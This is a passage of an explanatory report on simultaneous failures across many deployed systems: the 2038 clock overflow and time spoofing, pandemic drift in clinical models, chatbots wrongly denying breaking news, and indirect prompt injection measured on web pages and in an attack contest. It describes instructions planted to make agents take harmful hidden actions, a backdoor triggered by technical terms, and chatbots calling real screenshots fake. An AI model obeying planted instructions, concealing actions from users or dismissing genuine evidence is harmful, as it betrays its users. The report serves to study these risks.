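The count could be too low because it leaves out every device that can't be seen from the internet, including most equipment behind company firewalls and anything that runs unconnected. It could also be too high because the devices are only potentially affected. Owners may have repaired some, and others may merely print a wrong date. Kaspersky points out that the clock in a lighting system that switches on at seven each evening could go back to 1901 without anyone noticing.

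The evidence that particular products fail is better. Umbelino has confirmed effects on cars, routers, printers, alarms, smartwatches and e-book readers. He thinks nuclear submarines, power plants and missile systems could also be vulnerable, but he hasn't reported testing them. He also expects perhaps 1,000 times as many connected systems in 2038 as in 2000. That increase shows how much checking there is to do, but it is a poor guide to how many systems will fail. Control engineers before 2000 expected more faults than they found.

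Kaspersky found several partial lists of vulnerable products, but no common database and no tool that could produce a complete list. Umbelino says, "We don't even know where are all these systems that will break."

Even a full list of faulty devices would understate the disruption. A device with the wrong date will usually reject valid security certificates, so it loses contact with other machines even if its own programs handle the date correctly. Telstra's certificates were rejected for this reason, although their dates were valid.

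### How a false time signal can bring 2038 forward

A device overflows when its own clock passes the limit, whatever the real date is. Most devices get the time from outside, so anyone who can feed them a false time can choose when they overflow. "2038 can be any old day they like", according to *2038 is gonna be epoch!* (hack.lu, 2025), the abstract of Darley and Umbelino's conference talk about their experiments on real devices. The false time can come from fake satellite signals or a malicious time server, among other sources. Some systems warn their users when the date jumps, but machines that communicate only with other machines often don't raise an alarm.

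*Dover Fueling Solutions ProGauge MagLink LX4 Devices* (2025), an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a fault, CVE-2025-55068, in consoles that monitor fuel and water tanks around the world. The consoles cannot handle Unix times beyond a certain point. If the clock passes it, logins can fail and the console can become unavailable to its operators. CISA scores the fault at 8.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 8.8 on a newer one, mostly for the loss of service, since the fault doesn't leak any data. The manufacturer has released corrected software, and CISA knew of no attack that had used the fault when it published the advisory in September 2025.

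A month later, a second maker's tank gauge turned out to have a similar fault. *CVE-2025-55067* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a clock that goes back to 1901, which locks out administrators and disrupts functions including leak detection.

The Dover console partly supports Zahran and colleagues' doubts about how much an attacker gains from controlling a clock. CISA's advisory lists two other faults in the console that give an attacker full administrative access, and someone with that access has little need to change the date. The argument is weaker for devices that accept the time from a network or a satellite without checking it, because an attacker can change the clock without breaking into the device.

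To take down many devices at once, rather than one fuel station's console, an attacker needs a time source that the devices share. A false satellite signal works only within radio range of the transmitter. A time server high in the NTP hierarchy reaches further because, as UTS explains, each stratum 1 server "guides (or misleads) an entire server tree below it". Telstra's accidental outage shows how widely one bad time source can affect devices. It is evidence only of reach, because the false date was in 2006 and no 32-bit counter overflowed.

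Testing carries the same danger. Kaspersky advises isolating a system before setting its clock to 2038, so that the test signal can't reach other systems. Umbelino wants organisations to treat the overflow as a security vulnerability, partly because they already have procedures for ranking vulnerabilities and fixing the worst first. It is also easier to get money to fix a fault that an attacker could use this year than one due in 2038.

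### How the 2038 overflow differs from a leap-year fault

Most of the leap-year failures followed local time, so failures in New Zealand sometimes gave Europe a warning. The Unix count follows UTC, so no country will see the 2038 overflow happen elsewhere first. Every correctly set clock that still uses the signed 32-bit count will overflow in the same second on 19 January 2038 UTC, which will be Tuesday afternoon in New Zealand and late Monday evening in New York.

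Programmers have known about both the date and the GPS rollover for decades. The rollover has been in the official signal specification since at least 1993, according to Septentrio's *All You Need to Know about the GPS/GNSS Week Number Rollover*. New York and Telstra both had warnings about their receivers, but their systems still failed.

Fixing a counter overflow also takes more work than fixing a leap-year fault, which a programmer can often correct by changing one calculation. Widening a counter changes the size of a stored number, so every file, database and message that contains the number may need to change too, and machines that exchange it have to agree on the new size. Leap days also expose some of the faulty code every four years. The signed 32-bit count has never reached its limit on a correctly set clock, so engineers have learned about the effects of that overflow from tests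 and from software that handles future dates.

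## World events that changed the inputs of deployed models together

Engineers can calculate decades ahead when a counter will overflow, but nobody can predict the date of the next epidemic or coup. Such an event can affect an unchanged model whose code and clock work correctly. Within days or weeks, its instances at many sites receive inputs that were rare or absent in their training data.

Either of two things can change. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, a study of emergency admissions during COVID-19, separates them. Let x be a model's inputs, y the outcome it predicts and P a probability:

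data drift: P(x) changes over time
concept drift: P(y | x) changes over time

For a hospital, data drift means that different kinds of patients arrive. A model can still be accurate if the relationship it learned between records and outcomes also holds for the new patients. Concept drift means that patients whose records look the same as before now have different outcomes, for example because the hospital has changed its procedures, so the relationship the model learned is now wrong.

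### One sepsis model at 24 hospitals

COVID-19 is the best-documented case of an event reaching many copies of one deployed model. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients from their records and alerts staff when a high score suggests sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after the first COVID-19 case. The hospitals belonged to four health systems in different parts of the country. The researchers applied the same alert threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

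| Week, relative to the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of daily alerts rose by 43%.

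Part of the rise in the last column occurred because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, which left patients who were sicker on average. But cancellations alone can't increase the number of alerts. If all 953 patients with alerts had stayed and only others had left, the share would have risen to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from newly admitted patients, existing patients whose scores had risen, or both.

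Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unknown whether those extra alerts were mistakes. Many could have been correct, since more than a quarter of COVID-19 inpatients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. But even correct alerts can overload a ward, and hospitals had designed much of their response to the alerts around bacterial infections, which need different treatment from viral ones.

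The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many of them. The problem had built up over weeks, unlike the failure of the smelter computers, which all stopped together at midnight. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals, but the change varied more among the smaller ones. The study has no comparison group because the pandemic reached every hospital in it, so it cannot separate the effect of the virus from the effects of other changes the hospitals made that spring.

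### A risk score for five million veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration runs a larger system, the Care Assessment Needs score, which estimates a patient's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, examined its results for more than five million veterans a year. They recalculated every score with the algorithm's original coefficients, so a software update cannot explain the changes they found.

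The researchers found no significant drift in the scores from 2016 to 2018. However, the share of flagged patients who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The researchers estimate that this meant about 18,000 more false positives.

That sounds as if the algorithm had become worse at recognising patients at risk, but their figures suggest otherwise. The share of flags that are right depends on three numbers:

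correct flags = share of bad outcomes caught × rate of bad outcomes ÷ share of patients flagged

2016: 48% × 3.8% ÷ 10% ≈ 18%
2020: 48% × 3.0% ÷ 10% ≈ 14%

The algorithm caught about 48% of bad outcomes in both years. Those outcomes had become rarer, but the health service still flagged the top tenth of its patients. Flagging a fixed share also explains why veterans' doctors did not see a surge in flags. The sepsis model instead used a fixed threshold, which any number of patients could cross. The same event can therefore cause two models to fail differently because of a design choice outside their weights.

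The pandemic may not account for the whole decline. The share of correct flags fell most between the scores of December 2018 and December 2019, from about 18% to 16%. The 90-day period after the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, so only its last part overlapped with the pandemic. The share fell another 1.4 percentage points between the scores of December 2019 and December 2020.

Other monitoring has found no drift. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports on a program that helps doctors decide when to order blood cultures, which are tests for bacteria in the blood. From October 2021 to September 2022, the program handled 328 patients with COVID-19, although its training data had contained none. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, averaged 0.78, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 in the original tests.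 This shows that a model can still perform well when it encounters an unfamiliar disease, but the study began well after the first wave, so it can't show how the program would have performed in spring 2020.

Models' performance also declines without any dramatic event. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* attributes the decline to gradual changes in clinical practice, patients and information systems. Sometimes fixing a model only requires correcting a technical error that a new data standard introduced.

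### Chatbots that denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro

With language models, the unfamiliar inputs are often questions about the event itself. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife (Jacobson and Ramirez Uribe, 2026, *Fact-checking Donald Trump following U.S. attacks on Venezuela*). A little before nine that morning, New York time, the magazine *Wired* asked the free, default versions of four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro.

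ChatGPT replied that Maduro had not been captured and was still in power, according to Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026). Perplexity, a service built around web search, also denied the capture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 confirmed it.

Knowledge cutoffs cannot explain this split. ChatGPT 5.1's cutoff was September 2024, and Anthropic considered Claude's knowledge reliable only up to January 2025. Claude had access to the day's news through its search tool, and Gemini cited 15 sources. ChatGPT and Perplexity could also search the web.

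Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) blames the decision about whether to search. Searching takes time and money, so the software around a model makes that decision for each question, and the companies don't disclose how. Perplexity's spokesman told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computation on it. Such a rule may save money on an ordinary day, but it will misjudge questions about real events that sound absurd.

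Several people checked ChatGPT again over the following days and months. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the technology, described his check in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Journalists described theirs in Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) and Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (2026), and a blogger did so in Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*.

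| When | Who checked | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January, before 9 a.m. in New York | *Wired* | Denied the capture |
| A couple of hours later | Marcus | Apparently correct |
| Most of 3 January, Spanish time | Users cited by Levante-EMV | Denied it and called users' screenshots fake |
| About 24 hours later | Levante-EMV | Correct |
| 5 January | Columbia Journalism Review | Correct, after a web search |
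| 5 January (publication) | Republic World | Rejected the premise |
| April 2026 | Howling Infinite | Would not accept it |

ChatGPT did not go from wrong to right at a single moment. Levante-EMV supposed that the companies had updated their models overnight. Columbia Journalism Review thinks retraining is unlikely so quickly and suspects inconsistent decisions about when to search, which better fits the mixed answers of 5 January. But OpenAI could also have adjusted its search software during those days, and outsiders cannot check. The testers used different wordings, and possibly different versions and settings, so their results do not form a consistent series over time.

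The activation rate on 3 January is also unknown. To estimate it, someone would have had to send the same question to the same version hundreds of times that morning and count the denials. Only a handful of answers are available, and journalists and users published them largely because they were strikingly wrong.

An event also leads people to ask about older news. Three days after the capture, the philosopher Brian Earp was reading about Venezuela's opposition leader, María Corina Machado, and asked ChatGPT 5.2 why she had received the Nobel Peace Prize. The model insisted on a false claim about the 2025 prize (Earp, 2026, *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*). The committee had announced the award in October 2025, and the model's cutoff was the end of August, according to Rzeczpospolita. The gap in its knowledge was months old, but the capture gave many more people a reason to ask about Machado.

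### Why outdated models give the same wrong answer

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is the most systematic test of chatbots on current news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant accuracy problems in 20%.

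Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll had kept rising, while the number of hosts was fixed. The broadcasters chose their questions in advance, so these rates are much better evidence than a collection of striking mistakes. But they don't isolate the effect of recency. The question with the highest rate, at 48%, was "Is Trump starting a trade war?", which calls for judgement as well as recent information.

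RTHK's *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* adds that an assistant named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office.

These mistakes are more alike across models than ordinary ones. Two models that invent a date for an obscure battle may well give different years. But when a fact changes, the most likely wrong answer is the old right answer, which every model trained before the change has learned. Buying assistants from three different companies therefore gives little protection against this kind of error unless at least one of them searches reliably.

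*RealFactBench* (2025) tested how well language models check factual claims and found that they did much worse on later claims than on those from before 2024. The two sets contain different claims, so the later ones may also have been harder for other reasons.

By 2026 web search was standard in chatbots, but the errors continued. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, before and after publishing its own corrections. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some answers were right a few days later, while others remained wrong. Full Fact had picked claims that were already misleading people, so its count is weak evidence of how often chatbots get everyday questions wrong.

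Search can also introduce errors. After a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Perplexity's account on the social network X said he was "still alive", according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025). Grok, the chatbot built into X, described an authentic video of the shooting as a meme edit. Futurism found that it later acknowledged his death and then reversed itself again, calling the reports "satirical". A knowledge cutoff is fixed, so it can't explain these reversals. Grok may have drawn on different posts each time. In the first hours after an event, rumours and jokes may be easier to find than confirmed reports, and instances that retrieve the same ones can make the same mistake.

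### From a shared error to a shared harmful action

The earlier formula counted failures as N × r × a, the number of instances times reach times activation rate. Counting harmful actions requires another factor:

harmful actions = N × r × a × h

where h is the share of failures that lead to a harmful action by the system itself. The COVID-19 studies and the news tests bear on r and a. They contain no case in which h was above zero. The sepsis model alerted a nurse, who decided what to do, and the chatbots wrote text for a person to read. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025) classes the Kirk errors as an AI incident because they spread misinformation and confusion. That is a real harm, but the chatbots didn't delete, buy or break anything.

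The absence of such a case also doesn't show that h would be zero for agents, which can do more than write text. Automated trading is a closer comparison because programs can act on a headline before anyone has checked it, as happened after the false Associated Press message in 2013.

A model with no record of an event will usually treat the world as unchanged, so an agent making this mistake would mostly carry on with its work. It might keep booking flights to Caracas or paying an official who is no longer in office. Carrying on can cause harm, as can stopping, but an outdated belief about who governs Venezuela gives an agent no reason to do something destructive like wiping a disk.

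Models could cause damage more directly by dismissing real evidence. ChatGPT told users that their screenshots of the news were fake. An agent that filters a company's email might make the same judgement about genuine emergency messages and delete them as fraud. If the company's thousand other agents used the same model and filter, many of them might do so on the same morning. Nobody has reported a case like this, and the chatbot tests don't show how likely it is, because none of the chatbots managed email.

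A model that otherwise works as intended can make any of these errors if its information is missing or misleading. A harmful tendency that a war or an election could activate would be a different flaw, which asking a chatbot who the pope is would not reveal.

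## Pages and messages read by many AI systems at once

Unlike news of an event, a web page or mass email can show thousands of instances exactly the same words, chosen by its author.

### Instructions and cues

One way a shared text can affect a model is by containing an instruction that the model obeys, which security researchers call *indirect prompt injection*. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a hotel's page, and a hidden line on the page tells AI systems to recommend the hotel. If the agent obeys that line, it has followed the page's owner instead of its user. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the way many applications join the developer's instructions and the fetched page into a single text, with no reliable boundary between them.

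A text can also be a cue that sets off a flaw in a model without containing any instructions for it. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained models to have a backdoor that activated when ordinary technical terms appeared, including in text the models had retrieved.

A cue is harder to filter out than an instruction because it may be a normal sentence, with no orders to AI systems for a filter to look for. It also gives its writer less control over the harm, since it can only trigger whatever the existing flaw produces, while an instruction can specify the action.

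### What limits the reach of one page

Before a model can read a published page, a search service has to find the page, copy it into its index and rank it highly for some question. An agent then has to ask that question and open the page, and its software usually shortens the text before passing it to the model. Each step reduces the number of instances the text reaches. The shares below are invented.

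| Step | Share that continue | Instances left |
|---|---|---|
| Running that day | | 100,000 |
| Search for something the page covers | 2% | 2,000 |
| Find the page among their results | 30% | 600 |
| Open it | 50% | 300 |
| Receive the passage after shortening | 80% | 240 |

The reach is 240 of 100,000 instances, or 0.24%. The first step removes the most instances because agents do different jobs. A page about a question that nearly every agent asks, such as how to install a common piece of software, would lose far fewer at that step.

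If a service stores a copy of a page and gives it to every agent that asks, a new passage on the page reaches none of them until the service refreshes the copy. After that, the passage can reach all of them, and it can keep reaching them after the owner has deleted it from the page.

Messages skip most of these steps. An email sent to a mailing list goes to every address on it, and a news alert goes to every subscriber within seconds. The sender needs the recipients' addresses or control of a channel they already follow.

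### The false Associated Press message of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, intruders took control of such a channel, the Twitter account of the Associated Press, the American news agency. Shortly after 1 p.m. in New York, they posted that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 140 points, or 1%, in roughly two minutes. The companies in the broader S&P 500 index briefly lost about $136 billion in market value. Prices recovered within a few more minutes, after the agency's staff and the White House denied the report.

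The message was a cue, not an instruction to sell. Some trading firms were already using programs that scanned headlines and social media for important words and could place orders without human approval, and many commentators blamed these programs for the fall. The speed of the fall fits that explanation, but programs that trade on price movements alone would also have started selling after the first drop, and human traders can sell within two minutes. Public accounts don't establish how much of the selling came from each group.

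The falling price was probably a more important signal than the message for many of the traders, human or automatic. It reached everyone in the market at once, including those who had never seen the message. A false text that reaches few readers can therefore set off a much larger reaction through a second input that everyone shares.

Prices recovered quickly because buyers could push them back up as soon as they knew the report was false, but anyone who had sold at the bottom still lost money.

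### Two harmless flaws that people exposed by copying prompts

In September 2025, the question of whether there is a seahorse emoji spread on social media. There isn't one, but ChatGPT and other chatbots often said there was. They then printed a fish or horse emoji, retracted it and tried again, sometimes for many lines.

The programmer Theia Vogel examined the seahorse emoji problem in one of Meta's openly available Llama models. Its middle layers had combined the ideas of "seahorse" and "emoji" much as they would for an emoji that exists. The last step has to turn that combination into a symbol from a fixed list, which has no seahorse, so the model printed a similar emoji. The model could process the wrong animal as a mistake only after it was part of the text. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic also wrongly answered yes when she repeatedly asked whether a seahorse emoji exists. Many people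 wrongly remember seeing one, so the models may have learned the belief from similar text.

An existing flaw became visible when thousands of people typed the same question within a few days. The activation rate was high because the question left little room for variation. The damage was some wasted computing time.

The second case looked similar to users but had a different cause. In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to print the name David Mayer. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A few other names caused the same error, including those of people who had complained about false statements ChatGPT had made about them. OpenAI's models could print the names when developers used them through its programming interface, so the block was in a filter around the chatbot and not in the models' weights.

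Riley Goodside, an engineer known for finding odd behaviour in language models, showed that an image with the name in faint lettering could end a ChatGPT session. A web page containing the name could presumably have stopped ChatGPT from finishing a summary of the page.

The location of a flaw determines which systems share it and how quickly someone can repair it. A flaw in the weights is present wherever the model runs, including on other companies' servers. Removing it takes further training, though an operator can sometimes work around it by adding a line to the system prompt. A flaw in a filter affects only the services that use the filter, but it can affect every model behind them, even those with quite different weights. The operator can usually fix it by editing a list. Developers can quickly distinguish the two kinds of flaw by running the same model with and without the filter, as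 they in effect did here.

### Injected text already on public pages

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for phrases typical of prompt injection. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove articles and tutorials that only discuss the subject. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they found 9,676 pages containing instructions meant for AI systems, or about one in 124,000. The true number is higher, because the search could miss disguised instructions and those in other languages.

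Much of this text is defensive. Site owners want to keep programs from copying personal information or articles, or to find out whether a visitor is a machine. The largest group of instructions is meant to make the model produce nonsense. The researchers found 15,387 instructions, including some from two other sources, and only 157 were meant to make the model run a harmful command such as deleting a database.

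Google's threat intelligence teams also scanned Common Crawl and mostly found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and experiments by individual site owners. Some pages carried commands to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work as written. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google doesn't give the starting number. Neither scan covered most social media, where a text can spread much faster than on an ordinary website.

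In Khodayari and colleagues' combined collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, and one template appears on 1,018 hosts. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint also found templates shared between domains and took them as a sign of organised tools, though it saw no sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Repeated wording makes it more likely that many agents will encounter the same instruction, but it also makes the instruction easier to filter.

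Several features of these pages limit their reach. Instructions are rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones. More than half are in the headers that a server sends with a page, and software that passes only the extracted text to the model drops those headers. Most of the pages are also old, since 66% of those with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an instruction then. Agents come across these pages at different times, so any failures would look more like a steady rate of random errors than like a date flaw. Failures could become simultaneous if a site suddenly became popular, or if the owner of a much-visited site changed all its pages at once.

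### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 of the instructions they had found, each inside its original page and in four formats, and asked for a summary of the page. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the software had reduced the page to plain text and 1.1% when the model received the page's code, which can reveal that a passage is hidden from human readers. The rate was lower with code partly because the code was too long for some models, which then produced no usable answer. In six runs, the model recognized the instruction as an injection and followed it anyway.

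Those instructions were mostly crude. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a contest in which 464 people competed for prizes by trying to write better ones. Each participant controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, the text generally had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and hide this from the user. Out of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

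These percentages include every failed draft, so they are not activation rates. An attacker who wants to reach many agents would publish only the draft that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful texts on the same models, those that had worked on the Claude and GPT models succeeded at least half the time. Of the 240 instances in the earlier example, about four would obey a typical instruction from the public web (1.6%), while about 120 would obey a tested one (50%).

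The second figure is probably too high for a public page. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they wanted, while someone who posts a page has to write one text for agents whose tasks they can't see.

Newer models resist prompt injection better, but unevenly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. Anthropic published these results with Opus 5 in July 2026.

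| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If the attempts were independent, 15 of them would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 38%

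The measured figure is 20%, so successes probably cluster, with some situations easy to attack and others able to resist repeated attempts. An average rate can therefore hide a group of instances that would nearly all fail together because they are doing the same vulnerable job.

The software around a model also helps. Anthropic tested browser agents with an automated attacker that adapted its texts, and improved safeguards cut the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. For Opus 5, the company reported no successes in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero out of 129 is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. If all of an operator's agents use the same safeguards, a text that gets past them for one agent has a good chance of doing so for the rest.

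Companies' own figures are hard to compare. VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of agent with its Opus 4.8 model, OpenAI for one kind with GPT-5.5, and Google for none with its Gemini 3 models.

### Can one text defeat different models?

Running models from several companies is an obvious protection against a shared trigger. To test this against injection, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 texts that had succeeded against at least one model on 15 models. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an openly available model from Alibaba.

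Texts that had worked on a strong model were the most likely to work on others. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, though there were only 44 such texts. None of the texts that had worked on the Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants one text to work on a mix of models would therefore do best to write it against the model that is hardest to attack.

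One participant wrote 63 texts, differing only by a sentence or a few words, that together worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 situations. Because of those differences, they don't quite amount to a single universal attack. They still suggest that models from different companies share a weakness, perhaps because the companies use similar methods to train them to follow instructions.

Models also share mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Scaling Sameness*, the explainer cited earlier, adds that errors are most alike among the largest and most accurate models, according to Gradient Institute. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect match in how they rise and fall. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Part of the 0.77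 may come from the events themselves, because when something very unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, however they reasoned. The human range comes from earlier research, so the two groups may not have faced equally surprising events.

#### Why pairs of models don't reveal joint failure

Even accurate correlations between pairs of models can't show how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models each get half of their questions wrong, and knowing whether one model is wrong doesn't help predict whether any particular other model is. Three different patterns of errors fit this description.

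| Pattern | How often all three are wrong |
|---|---|
| The number of wrong models is always 0 or 2 | 0% |
| The three models are fully independent | 12.5% |
| The number of wrong models is always 1 or 3 | 25% |

In the first and last patterns, the four possible combinations of right and wrong are equally common. In all three patterns, every pair of models has a correlation of zero, yet the chance that every model fails ranges from zero to one in four. Measuring how often they all fail therefore requires counting those cases directly.

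*When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) studied 67 models from 21 providers. Its June 2026 version reported that every model failed the same 5.2% of questions in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A statistical model that explained the correlations between pairs of models by a single shared factor had predicted 2.3%. The gap seemed to show that very different models shared a blind spot.

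The result was wrong. *CO · FAILURE* (2026), the project's own web page, reported in September 2026 that an audit had traced all 17 questions involved to errors in the evaluation. In 16 cases the grading was defective, for instance because the answer key gave "x=5" in a form that no model's response could match, and in the other an answer had been cut off. The project's other results changed in the same way.

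| Questions | All models wrong, June 2026 | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| Hard science questions without answer options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| Programming problems | 7.9% | none |

The 54 science questions are those that someone can answer without seeing the options. The count of zero rises to four if the grading rule requires all five judges to agree. The only other question that every model still got wrong was one of 124 in MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, and reviewers thought that question was ambiguous.

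The original error was itself a common-cause failure. Sixty-seven models appeared to fail together because they were all graded against the same faulty answer key. When many systems seem to go wrong at once, the fault may be in something they share, including the tool used to measure them.

The corrected result is encouraging for people who combine models to solve hard problems, because at least one model usually has the right answer. It is much less informative about triggers. Requiring all 67 models to fail is a very strict test, since a company that uses three models is exposed if just those three fail. Zero out of 330 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, and an attacker needs only one text that works.

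More importantly, the questions in MATH-500 were chosen because they are difficult, whereas the competitors searched for injected texts that break many models. Difficulty has little to do with whether models fail together. The seahorse question is easy, yet models made by different companies gave the same wrong answer to it. Two models that fail the same mathematics problem may also give different wrong answers, while two agents that obey the same injected instruction attempt the same action.

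## How language models infer the date and what a knowledge cutoff does

A web page affects only the instances that read it, but every instance of a model has learned from the same training data. That data gives the model a default idea of what year it is, and every instance relies on that default when nothing in its input gives the date.

### Four ways to get the date

The simplest way for a model to get the date is to be told it, usually in the system prompt. In the Llama 3.2 template that Zahran and colleagues reproduce, the date appears just below the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model has both dates it needs to work out how old its information is. An agent may also have a clock tool, which helps only if the agent calls it.

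Documents give indirect clues to the date, such as the date of an email or the name of an office holder. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) found in *Set the Clock* that a model can infer the year from such clues. A few solved questions with answers from one year helped it answer other questions as of that year.

Without any of these, a model falls back on a guess from its training. To measure that guess, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used two tasks. The first relies on grammar. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model will usually continue with "was", while for a distant future year it will prefer "will". The current year implied by the model's grammar is

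the first year y for which P(was, were | "In y there") < P(is, are, will | "In y there")

For 13 models not yet trained as chatbots, the implied year was on average ten months away from the end of the training data.

The second task consists of ten differently worded questions about what year it is. OLMo2-1B is a small open model with data up to 2023. Before it was trained on example conversations, its answers averaged 2011 and varied by decades. After that training, it answered 2023 to every prompt. When the researchers added 200 to all the years in the conversations, the model answered 2223. The year a chatbot gives by default therefore depends heavily on the conversations its developers chose for the later stages of training.

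### When a stated date conflicts with training

When a model is asked for the year, a date stated in the prompt often overrides the year it would otherwise give. Van Adrichem and colleagues put a sentence giving the current year in the system prompt, and tested each year from 1900 to 2250. OLMo2-1B repeated the stated year 94.6% of the time if its training had included a system prompt with a year in it, and 50.7% otherwise. But its verb tenses hardly changed, and matched the stated year in only 1.7% of cases.

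That figure is so low partly because only 12 of the 351 years the researchers tested fell between 2019 and 2030, and the year implied by the tenses never left that range. The six correct results (1.7% of 351) must therefore all be among those 12, so the tenses were right about half the time for dates near the end of the model's training data. An operator would rarely state any other kind of date.

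Other models varied widely over the same 351 years.

| Model | Gives the stated year | Verb tense matches it |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Larger models were not reliably better, as the two Gemma models show. A model may also give the right year and still write about last year's election as if it had not happened yet. It is unclear whether this mismatch affects an agent's decisions as well as its grammar.

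Giving a model an earlier date does not remove what it has learned about later years. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models to assume an earlier date. One task set the date to 1 September 2022 and asked for Meta's share price a year later. The researchers counted an answer as a leak if it was within 3% of the real price and the model could also recall that price when asked directly. A lucky forecast could be counted as a leak, but the results held with other thresholds. Across the tasks, the models often used later facts, and telling them not to did not solve the problem.

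A model with training data up to 2025 has learned facts that contradict a stated date of 2022. If the stated date is 2028, a document in its input might contradict it, but nothing in its weights can. This helps testers who set the clock forward to look for date-related flaws, as long as their test documents have matching dates.

A model might also take an impossible date as a sign that it is being tested. Liu and colleagues measured whether models kept to the false date, and van Adrichem and colleagues measured which year models gave or implied. Neither experiment shows whether models use the date to infer that they are being tested.

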